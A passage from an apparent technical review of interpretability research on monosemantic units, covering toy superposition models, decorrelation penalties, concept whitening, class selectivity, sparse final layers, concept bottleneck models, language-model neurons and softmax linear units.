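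On the decoder task, changing only the learning rate (the size of each training step) produced very different units at the same loss. At low rates, most units were polysemantic and responded to a large fraction of the features. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out the algorithm these units used. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic unit each, five had two, and the remaining four had units that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. The loss has several minima of equal depth, and the learning rate influenced which one the network reached. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that no path of equal loss connects these minima, because monosemanticity would otherwise have kept drifting after the loss levelled off.

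The monosemantic units had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias helps because compression makes every feature look slightly present. If P gives each feature a random direction of length one in the 64 dimensions, two such directions typically overlap by about 1/8. With eight features active, the reading for an absent feature is then typically off by about 0.2, so a unit that stays at zero until the reading is well above 0.2 filters out most of this interference. In the trained networks, the monosemantic units began to respond when their feature reached a strength of about 0.4. When features were four times rarer and interfered less, the units began to respond at about 0.3.

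This suggested a way to choose the minimum on purpose. Jermyn and colleagues started all biases near −1, so low that no unit was active and the network could not learn. A small weight decay pulled the biases toward zero, gradually bringing units into use, and the researchers switched it off for the second half of training. These networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a loss comparable to that of untreated networks. They were about as monosemantic as the best network trained with an L1 penalty. The L1 penalty changes which minimum is lowest, and too much of it harms the task, whereas the negative start leaves the final loss unchanged and affects only which minimum training reaches. However, it requires tuning the decay rate to the task.

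Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of polysemantic units, almost exactly as many as there were input dimensions: 65 for 64 dimensions, 33 for 32 and 130 for 128. Together, these units add a small amount to every output, in proportion to the strength of the feature and usually between 9 and 16% of its value. Deleting a feature's own unit would leave this contribution in place. When a feature has two monosemantic units, the second makes the estimate more accurate for strong features, so an editor would have to change both.

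On the absolute-value task, by contrast, more monosemantic networks had a lower loss. Negative initial biases were no longer enough to make a network monosemantic, and several networks that started with biases of −1 ended up largely polysemantic. Monosemanticity also required a high learning rate or a slower decay of the biases. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that the task is harder and takes longer to learn, so with fast decay the biases leave the useful negative range before the units have specialized in particular features. Slower decay fixes this but makes training longer.

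Adding units also lowered the loss on the decoder task until the layer reached 512 units, one per feature. Beyond that the loss barely improved, and the additional units mostly increased the number of monosemantic ones. The negative start had no measurable effect on the loss with 16 to 128 units, raised it slightly with 256 to 512, and lowered it with more than 512. Computation grows in proportion to the number of units. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce it by removing connections at random before training, but even modest weight sparsity raised the loss so much that a smaller dense layer did better for the same computation. This result does not rule out methods that choose connections during training.

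Adding units also does not help if too many features are present at once. Monosemanticity began to fall when inputs averaged 16 features, a quarter of the number of input dimensions, and almost no monosemantic units remained when they averaged 128.

### Features that share a unit by chance

Even with plenty of units, two features can end up on the same one by accident. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and name regularization (penalties such as L1) and noise in the units among its causes. Their online write-up, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the case of an L1 penalty. The network resembles the first one by Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many units as features, no biases, and an L1 penalty on its activations. Every training input contains exactly one feature. If Wᵢ now stands for the list of activations that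 feature i produces, the loss is

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

At the start of training, each feature activates every unit by a small random amount. The first term enlarges each weight in proportion to its current size, while the L1 penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. If ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.9 and λ is 0.04, for example, weights above 0.1 grow and weights below 0.1 shrink. This threshold rises as the length of Wᵢ approaches one, until only one nonzero weight is left. The feature usually ends up activating only the unit that responded to it most strongly before training.

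With m units, two given features have the same strongest unit with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, the features interfere, and training drives at least one of them off the unit. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU on the output removes the interference, and both stay. With n features, the expected number of shared units is therefore about

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

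The formula gives 64 shared units for 256 features in a layer of 256 units, and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula. The layer would need more than 16,000 units to bring the expected number below one. Accidental sharing should be rare with only six features, as in the experiment with categories by Whittington and colleagues, and this may be why every category there got its own units.

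In this network, the L1 penalty helps to produce the polysemantic units. It concentrates each feature on one unit, but the penalty is the same whether or not that unit already represents another feature. A decorrelation penalty would not separate two features that share a unit either. If a unit is 1 for one feature and −1 for another, equally common one, its average is zero, and since no two features occur together, its correlation with every other unit is exactly zero.

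A commenter on the write-up objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they sometimes did. The lead author replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect needed testing. The write-up also proposes a still untested way to separate features that share a unit, by copying the unit, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy and continuing training. The hope is that each copy will keep one feature.

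### What carries over to language models

Some of these findings depend little on the artificial data. A network with too few units can lower its loss by using the same units for several rare features, and this holds for any features that seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues expect real networks to show superposition and to have both monosemantic and polysemantic units within a layer. They note that in InceptionV1, an image classifier, polysemantic units are more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer. They are much less sure that the pentagons and other regular shapes will appear in real networks.

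Independence is a more fragile assumption. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) write that one can confidently call a unit polysemantic when it combines features that are independent and do not interact in the data. In real text, a unit that responds to two related features may represent something broader. Correlation also changes how a network stores features. When Elhage and colleagues made pairs of features always occur together, the network gave them perpendicular vectors if it had room and neighbouring vectors if it did not. When it had room for only one vector per pair, it stored the sum of the two features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues (2026) report that networks given word lists from internet text arranged the words by how often they occurred together. Overlap between the words present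 in a list helped the network reconstruct it, so minimising all overlap would have removed something useful.

The finding that monosemantic units need not raise the loss depends on the loss function. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one unit could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic units. They explain this with an example of four equally common features, A to D. Only one feature is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. The network has a single unit, which is either on or off. If the unit responds only to A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit responds to both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69. Under squared error,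 both arrangements have a loss of 0.5, so the polysemantic unit has no advantage.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. Their example shows this only for layers with fewer units than features. With four units, one for each feature, the loss would fall to zero without any features sharing a unit. But language models may well have far more useful features than units. Elhage and colleagues give the example of features for particular people with little public presence, who probably come up less than once in a million tokens.

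## Image classifiers with whitened units, selective units or sparse final layers

Researchers who study image classifiers have no complete list of features to check units against, so they have relied on labelled objects, image classes and the judgement of volunteers. The earliest studies were meant to improve accuracy, so they did not examine the meaning of units.

### Decorrelation as a guard against overfitting

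Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, noticed that overfitting and covariance between units tend to fall together. Both fall when a network gets more training data, and both fall with dropout, a method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. To find out whether lower covariance would itself reduce overfitting, they penalised it directly:

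P = ½ Σ cov(aᵢ, aⱼ)², summed over all i ≠ j

They called this penalty DeCov. Unlike Oskin's penalty, it depends on the scale of the activations, so halving every activation cuts it to a sixteenth without making the units any less correlated. But the gains in accuracy do not seem to come from smaller weights alone, since an ordinary penalty on large weights barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.

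DeCov lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images from 100% to 88.8% and raised accuracy on new images from 75.2% to 79.7%, narrowing the gap between the two from 24.8 points to 9.1. Dropout alone reached 77.5% on new images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, dropout reached 43.6%, DeCov reached 40.3%, and the two together reached 45.1%. Adding DeCov to networks already fully trained with dropout did not improve them.

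Rodríguez, Gonzàlez and colleagues (2016), in *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations*, penalised similar weight vectors instead of similar activations. Their penalty, OrthoReg, is

P = Σ log(1 + exp(λ(cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) − 1))), summed over all i ≠ j, with λ = 10

A pair of identical weight vectors adds 0.69 to this sum, a pair with a cosine of 0.5 adds 0.007, and a perpendicular pair adds less than 0.0001. Vectors that point in opposite directions add even less, so the penalty has almost no effect on them. On handwritten digits, this version gave a lower error than one that penalised positive and negative cosines equally.

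OrthoReg also requires much less computation, because it needs no statistics from the data. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that DeCov requires about a million times as much computation as OrthoReg for a network with 110 layers.

| Penalty | Network | Images | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCov | Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 79.7% |
| DeCov | Small convolutional network | CIFAR-100 | 38.5% | 40.3% |
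| DeCov | Network in Network | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 58.7% | 58.9% |
| OrthoReg | Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| OrthoReg | Wide residual network | CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| OrthoReg | Wide residual network | House numbers (SVHN) | 98.4% | 98.5% |

The OrthoReg networks started out much stronger and already used other methods to reduce overfitting, so the table does not show which penalty is better.

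In one DeCov experiment, Cogswell and colleagues trained a network to name two handwritten digits placed side by side. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9. The test images had no such pattern, so a network that had learned to use one digit as a clue to the other would make mistakes. DeCov raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.7% on the left digit and from 96.8% to 98.0% on the right digit, which the pattern affected more.

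The experiment did not test whether DeCov gave the two digits separate units. The final layer can use mixed units as easily as separate ones, so accuracy is weak evidence of how the digits were divided among the 500 hidden units.

### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) presents a method meant to give chosen units a known meaning. It replaces a batch normalisation layer, which centres each unit's activations and scales them to equal variance, with a layer that also decorrelates the units and then rotates them.

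The first step subtracts the mean activations μ and multiplies the result by a matrix W that satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's activations. This whitens the layer but does not determine the rotation.

The second step uses labelled examples to choose the rotation. For each concept j, the experimenter supplies a set of images that show it. The method then looks for perpendicular axes q₁, q₂ and so on that maximise

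Σⱼ (average of qⱼ · W(z − μ) over the images of concept j)

If the first concept is "airplane", the first axis, q₁, turns toward the direction in which pictures of airplanes have the largest average value. The layer outputs QᵀW(z − μ), where the columns of Q are the axes, so the first unit gives the value along the "airplane" axis. Most training steps improve the classification with Q fixed, and every twentieth step also adjusts Q to fit the concept images while the rest of the network stays fixed.

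The concept labels can come from different images than the ones the network classifies. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms and airfields, but took their concepts from a separate collection of photographs with 80 kinds of labelled object. They started from trained networks, replaced one layer and trained for one more pass through the data. Across four network designs, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.6 to +0.2 points.

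The measure of an axis's purity was its AUC, the probability that a random image of the concept scores higher on the axis than a random image of one of the other 79 objects. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Concept | AUC in layer 2 | AUC in layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Person | 0.757 | 0.966 |
| Bed | 0.692 | 0.906 |

These axes were generally purer than the best single unit of an ordinary network, and purer than directions other methods found in such a network after training. But an axis could also respond strongly to images that didn't contain the object it was labelled with. In layer 2, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, and a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on it than on the "bed" axis. Even in later layers, a picture of a sunset rose in rank on the "airplane" axis, and Chen and colleagues suggest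 that the network may use sky to detect aeroplanes. The AUC would not reveal this, because it compares aeroplanes only with other objects on the list.

Training with concept labels alone separated the concepts less well than concept whitening did. In a control experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the ordinary layer and trained its first few units to classify the concepts. They then divided the cosine similarity between images of different concepts by the similarity between images of the same concept. This ratio was 0.94 in the ordinary network, 0.85 in the control and 0.35 with concept whitening.

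Another experiment measured how much classification depended on each axis by shuffling that axis's values among the test images and recording the increase in loss. Shuffling the "airplane" axis raised the loss considerably for airfields but hardly at all for bedrooms. Of the experiments on whitened units, this comes closest to an edit with a check for off-target effects, although it covers only a few hand-picked classes.

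Most of the axes have no label, and the alignment step doesn't give them a meaning. Chen and colleagues had this problem with a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as malignant or not. Concept whitening raised its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, from 71.7% to 72.3%. The whitened layer had 512 axes, but they had labels for only two concepts, "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm". Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference, and the size axis was more important than roughly three quarters of the others. The most important axis had no label. From the images that activated it, Chen and colleagues guessed that it was related to the lesion's border, which doctors also use in diagnosis.

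Whitened units also cannot all exactly match correlated concepts, because the units themselves are uncorrelated. Chen and colleagues give the example of "airplane" and "sky", and suggest decorrelating groups of units from each other, rather than every unit, so that related concepts could share a group and stay correlated within it.

### Raising and lowering class selectivity

An image classifier comes with one set of labels for free, namely the classes it has to predict. Many researchers have therefore described a unit by the class that activates it most. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need such units. They measured the class selectivity of a unit as

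SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its strongest class and μ_rest is its mean activation for all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Earlier studies had mostly deleted selective units from finished networks, which cannot show whether the network had to learn them in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos instead added the average index to the training loss:

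total loss = task loss − α × average SI

A positive α rewards selectivity, and a negative α penalises it.

Reducing selectivity, up to a point, did not hurt accuracy and sometimes improved it. In ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on 200 classes of small photographs, lowering the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its starting value when the index reached 0.12, and fell further when the index dropped below 0.10. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by 2 points.

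Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength Leavitt and Morcos tried. In ResNet18, even the smallest positive α lowered it significantly, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%. In the smaller network, the penalty also left some units permanently inactive. Accuracy still collapsed with an activation function that prevents this, so inactive units alone can't explain the loss. At a strength that already harmed accuracy, most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs, so they had not become selective by going inactive on most images.

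A network could lower a penalty on selectivity by rotating its code, so that no single unit is selective but some combination of units still is. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this by searching each layer for the rotation with the highest selectivity. As expected, the best rotation was always more selective than the units themselves, but its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed nearly the same. Overall, the penalty removed much of the selectivity rather than just moving it into combinations of units.

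How much this matters for interpretability depends on whether a class-selective unit also represents a single concept, and a simple calculation suggests that it can fail to. Suppose that half of 200 classes are animals. A unit that responds with 1 to every animal and 0 to everything else has a mean response of 1 for its strongest class and 99/199 for the rest, so its index is 0.34. A unit that responds only to goldfish and school buses has an index of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. The unit with two unrelated concepts therefore scores much higher than the unit with one easily named concept.

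Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge a related weakness, that a unit with some information about many classes gets a low selectivity index. Their results show that forcing units to specialise in classes harms a classifier. This may be because parts such as fur, wheels and windows are useful for recognising many classes, and units that detect them have a low index. The results do not show that units for such parts would be harmful, or that a network loses its single-concept units when its class selectivity falls.

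### Neighbouring units with similar weights

The same ambiguity affects a more recent experiment, whose penalty does nearly the reverse of OrthoReg. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, arranged the units of a layer on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbours:

P = α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring units i and j

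This penalty, called TopoLoss, comes from earlier work on networks that resemble the brain, where neurons with similar functions often lie close together. Ranka and colleagues used it to train a vision transformer, which treats image patches as tokens, on 100 classes of photographs. They trained three networks from different random starts at each penalty strength.

The selectivity score is the entropy of a unit's activation across the classes, rescaled so that 1 means the unit responds to only one class and 0 means it responds equally to all of them. The strongest penalty raised average selectivity from 0.234 to 0.236, which is within the variation between random starts.

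They then looked at groups of units. For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 units that the class activated most, copied those units' activations from an image of that class into an image of another class, and measured how much the output scores changed. They divided this change by the effect of copying 16 random units.

| α | Accuracy | Selectivity | Effect of class-related units relative to random units |
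|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 0.234 | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 0.235 | 2.27 |
| 1.0 | 59.6% | 0.236 | 2.79 |

The penalty therefore gives the units that respond most to a class more influence on the output, even though units are no more selective on average. Someone who wants to change how the network treats a class would have a better idea of which 16 units to change. It is unknown whether changing them would affect other classes. Ranka and colleagues describe the groups as causally sufficient, but the experiment did not test sufficiency in the sense used earlier, because the rest of the network stayed in place.

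The increase from 1.68 to 2.79 is highly significant across all 60 combinations of class and network (p < 0.0001), but those combinations come from only three networks per setting. A test that treats each network as one observation gives p = 0.08. In a smaller transformer with four layers, the ratio never exceeded 1.42.

It is also unclear whether the grid is responsible. Ranka and colleagues chose the 16 units by activation, not position, and measured the distances between them afterwards. The average distance was 10.60 grid steps without the penalty and 9.95 with the strongest one, compared with 10.62 for random units. At α = 0.1 the distance did not change measurably, although the influence of the units had already risen to 2.27. The penalty may therefore work partly through a mechanism other than clustering.

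Ranka and colleagues also report a sign of reduced superposition. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using only some of many candidate features at a time. The autoencoder used 11% fewer active features on the network with the strongest penalty. But the number of active features also closely followed the classifier's accuracy, so that network's slightly lower accuracy might explain the drop. The reported averages are also puzzling because they exceed 1,100 active features, when the autoencoder should keep 32 active.

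Ranka and colleagues note that measuring selectivity by class may be too coarse to detect units that respond to textures or parts. The lack of change in selectivity is good evidence that units did not become class detectors, but much weaker evidence that each unit still mixes concepts as much as before.

### Sparse final layers

All of these methods change the hidden units. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the hidden units of trained networks unchanged and replaced only the final layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the last hidden units, with a simpler one. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the original layer has a weight for each of 2,048 units for every class, so a complete explanation of one score has 2,048 terms.

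Wong and colleagues froze the rest of the network and fitted new final weights β with a penalty called the elastic net:

λ [ ½(1 − α) Σ βⱼ² + α Σ |βⱼ| ]

As in the L1 penalty, the absolute values push small weights to zero. If two correlated units carry nearly the same information, the squared term tends to include both in the sum, so the explanation does not depend on an arbitrary choice between them. Wong and colleagues fitted the layer at many values of λ and kept the sparsest version whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, this left 20 to 30 units per class.

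They then tested how well a small set of units accounts for the predictions, first by keeping only the units with the largest weights (ten per class for images and five for text), and then by removing only those units.

| Task | Final layer | Accuracy with all units | With the strongest units only | With the strongest units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
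| ImageNet | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Ten kinds of scene | Dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Ten kinds of scene | Sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

With the sparse layers, the listed units were nearly sufficient and clearly necessary. For a dense layer, a list of the largest weights can be misleading. The five strongest units in the dense layer for film reviews did little better than guessing between positive and negative, and the network hardly needed them. The sparse layer lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on ImageNet and 5.9 points on the ten kinds of scene, but raised it by 4.4 points on one of the text tasks, detecting insults.

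Wong and colleagues used a crowdsourcing site to test whether people understood the sparse networks better. Each participant saw pictures representing five of the units used for a class, with their weights but not the class name, and then picked which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. Participants were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, where guessing would give 33.3%. Some of this difference is probably because five units make up a much larger part of a sum over 25 units than of a sum over 2,048. Units from the sparse layer also seemed easier to recognise, since participants could name the activating pattern in 20% more cases.

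Both layers use the same hidden units, so the sparse layer cannot have made any unit more monosemantic. At best, it selected units that were already clear.

Wong and colleagues also tested whether the explanations could predict how the network would behave on altered inputs. In film reviews, they replaced a word that a unit responded to positively with one that the same unit responded to negatively. This changed the predicted sentiment 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one. They also examined a classifier of toxic comments whose developers had trained it not to treat mentions of religions or nationalities as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer showed that the classifier now treated such words as strong signs of a harmless comment. When the word "christianity" was added to toxic comments that the sparse version had caught, it accepted 74.4% of them. The original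 network, with its dense layer, accepted 62.2% of the same altered comments, so it shared the fault that the sparse layer had exposed.

For over 30% of the sparse ImageNet classifier's errors, setting a single unit to zero corrected the prediction. Participants who did not know the true or predicted class judged that the image contained the pattern of the wrong class's strongest unit in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a random unit. Finding these units helps explain why an error happened, but permanently setting them to zero would be risky because they also contribute to correct predictions on other images.

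### Similar accuracy with very different explanations

A sparse layer gives a short list of units, but a person still has to work out what each unit means. Concept bottleneck models avoid this step by giving every unit in one layer a name, such as "red bill" or "white belly", and computing the class scores from those units alone. The names make the explanation readable if they are correct. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) examines how often the names are correct.

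They used two collections of photographs in which people had recorded the properties visible in each image. One has 200 species of bird and 312 properties. For each image, the model switches on a small number of concepts and classifies the image from those. Panousis and Marcos measured three things: accuracy A, sparsity S (the share of concepts that are off) and precision P (the share of the active concepts that are really in the image). They combined them into one score:

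Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

Clarity is the harmonic mean of S, P and A, so it is low whenever any of the three is low. With S = 0.955, P = 0.196 and A = 0.697, Clarity is 0.40, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.62.

They compared two ways of deciding whether a concept is present. The first is a predictor trained on the recorded properties. The second doesn't need those properties and instead uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to measure how well the image matches the concept's name. The table shows four of the models for birds, with the number of active concepts calculated from the reported sparsity.

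| Source of the concept scores | Image model | Accuracy | Active concepts out of 312 | Share of active concepts really present | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Smaller | 69.7% | 14 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Trained predictor | Smaller | 69.6% | 12 | 53% | 0.69 |
| CLIP | Larger | 83.2% | 51 | 15% | 0.33 |
| Trained predictor | Larger | 77.5% | 11 | 54% | 0.72 |

The first two models are almost identical in accuracy and sparsity, but about eleven of the fourteen concepts that the first model lists for a typical bird are wrong, compared with about six of twelve for the second. The first model can still classify birds because its final layer works even when the names are wrong. If the unit called "red bill" is active on a certain species for some other reason, it is just as useful for recognising that species. CLIP was close to chance at detecting the recorded properties of birds, with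 an AUC of 0.54. As with concept whitening, the units got their meaning from labels, which sparsity could not replace.

Several published methods that make the final layer sparse, much as Wong and colleagues did, had the same problem. One of them, the Label-Free CBM, reached 70.1% accuracy with 96% of its concepts off, but only 17% of its active concepts were correct. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these methods, which were designed for much larger lists of concepts.

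Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images each, along with each concept's weight in the decision, and asked how likely the model was to have classified the image correctly. The average answer for a model correlated with its Clarity (r = 0.97) and with precision alone (0.94), but not significantly with accuracy (−0.47). The published p-values correspond to a comparison of only eight models, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.94 means little. Leaving sparsity out of the Clarity score did not change the correlation.

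The study measured participants' trust, and people can trust a model that is wrong. Their confidence did not follow the models' accuracy, which suggests that correct concept names make a prediction more convincing whether or not it is right. The test by Wong and colleagues was harder to pass in this respect, because participants had to predict what the network would do and were checked against its output.

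## Language models whose units compete to be active

Nobody has labelled every concept in ordinary text, so researchers judge a language model's neurons by reading the text that activates them or by tracing their effects on the output. How much a sparsity rule can improve the neurons' interpretability depends on how interpretable they are without it, which researchers have debated publicly since October 2026.

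### Neurons trained without a penalty

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) set out the older view that the neuron is the obvious unit of a network's computation but a poor unit for understanding it. The median neuron in its one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features.

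Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, reports a very different picture with better tools and newer models. The neurons in most of these models differ slightly from those described at the start. Each has two read rows, g and u, and its activation is

a = Swish(g · z) × (u · z), where Swish(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If g · z is 3 and u · z is −2, the activation is 2.86 × −2, or −5.7, and the neuron adds its write column with the sign reversed. Positive and negative activations can occur in different contexts and have opposite effects, so Cammarata counts them as two poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

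The result depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines, which Cammarata treats as offshoots of the main job. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the 90% figure, since it changes with the threshold for weak activations and with how finely one divides concepts.

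Cammarata also retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the retrained model, which had the same size and training data. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but did not combine unrelated ones. If this holds generally, better training alone may provide some of the benefit that researchers hope to get from sparsity penalties.

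In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested similar claims in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier components drove each neuron's strong activations and how later components used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were polysemantic.

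AI agents also ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Using only the description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is rarely close to a neuron's subject. A harder test replaced the neuron's real activations with token-by-token predictions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

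A model that needs only a small share of its neurons on each token can still need a large number of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so a full account of one prediction may become longer even as the individual neurons become easier to read. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center raises a similar objection, reported in *Media Monitor* (2026), that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

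Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the output. They translated write columns into words with the J-lens, which estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in text. The readings are approximate. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, and built a version that discards most of those positions.

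How interpretable a neuron appears can depend on whether it is judged by its inputs or its output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output in two unrelated contexts: questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and questions about who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of them doesn't mention John, but its output has one clear meaning. Deleting it would still affect both facts, so a consistent output does not guarantee that an edit will change only the intended fact.

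Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represent related concepts. Neurons were more practical for broader changes in behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models about as well with the write columns of selected neurons as with methods that require training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that about 100 neurons control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Their neuron-based explanations were as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoder features, which researchers had adopted because neurons seemed uninterpretable.

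There is also a theoretical reason to expect less mixing in neurons than in the rest of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 neurons across 12 layers communicate through a residual stream of only 768 numbers. The toy networks with more features than units may therefore resemble the residual stream more than a feed-forward layer.

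The figures from 1.7% to 90% come from different models and use different definitions of a readable neuron, so none can serve as a general baseline for a sparsity rule. Such a rule has to be compared with an ordinary network scored in the same way.

### Softmax linear units

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues made such a comparison with an activation function called the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. Ordinary activation functions treat each unit separately. SoLU multiplies each unit's input by its share in a softmax over the whole layer:

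SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The shares add up to one, so a unit can gain only at the expense of the others. Three units are enough to show the effect:

| Inputs to units A, B and C | Softmax shares | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 2.53, 0.11, 0 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 1.46, 1.46, 0 |

The input to A is the same in both rows, but its output falls from 2.53 to 1.46 because B has become more active. This resembles the inhibition in Földiák's network, except that the formula fixes its strength, so the network doesn't have to learn it.

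SoLU also favours putting a feature on one unit rather than spreading it over several. With four units, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into (3.79, 0, 0, 0), which is almost unchanged, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has lost three quarters of its length.

SoLU alone made the language models worse at predicting text. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a layer normalisation step after it, which subtracts the layer's average output and divides by the standard deviation. The resulting models performed about as well as ordinary ones, and a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of their neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

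Normalisation also partly undoes the competition. Suppose the inputs to four units are 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. SoLU reduces them to 0.06, −0.04, 0.06 and −0.04, so all four units look inactive. Their average is 0.01 and their standard deviation is 0.05, so normalisation turns them into 1, −1, 1 and −1. A later layer can then easily use the pattern, although it is spread over every unit. If one unit were strongly active, the standard deviation would be much larger, and the faint pattern would remain small after normalisation.

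Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models worked this way, storing some features on single units and others in small activations. SoLU may therefore have made the features in small activations harder to interpret than before. A person who reads only the text that activates a neuron most strongly would miss these features, so the 60% figure may overstate how much of the network had become interpretable.

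Normalisation also complicates editing. Setting the first of the four faint outputs to zero changes the normalised values from 1, −1, 1 and −1 to 0.12, −0.86, 1.59 and −0.86, so an edit to one unit changes every unit's contribution.

### Top-k, L1 and decorrelation in the same small model

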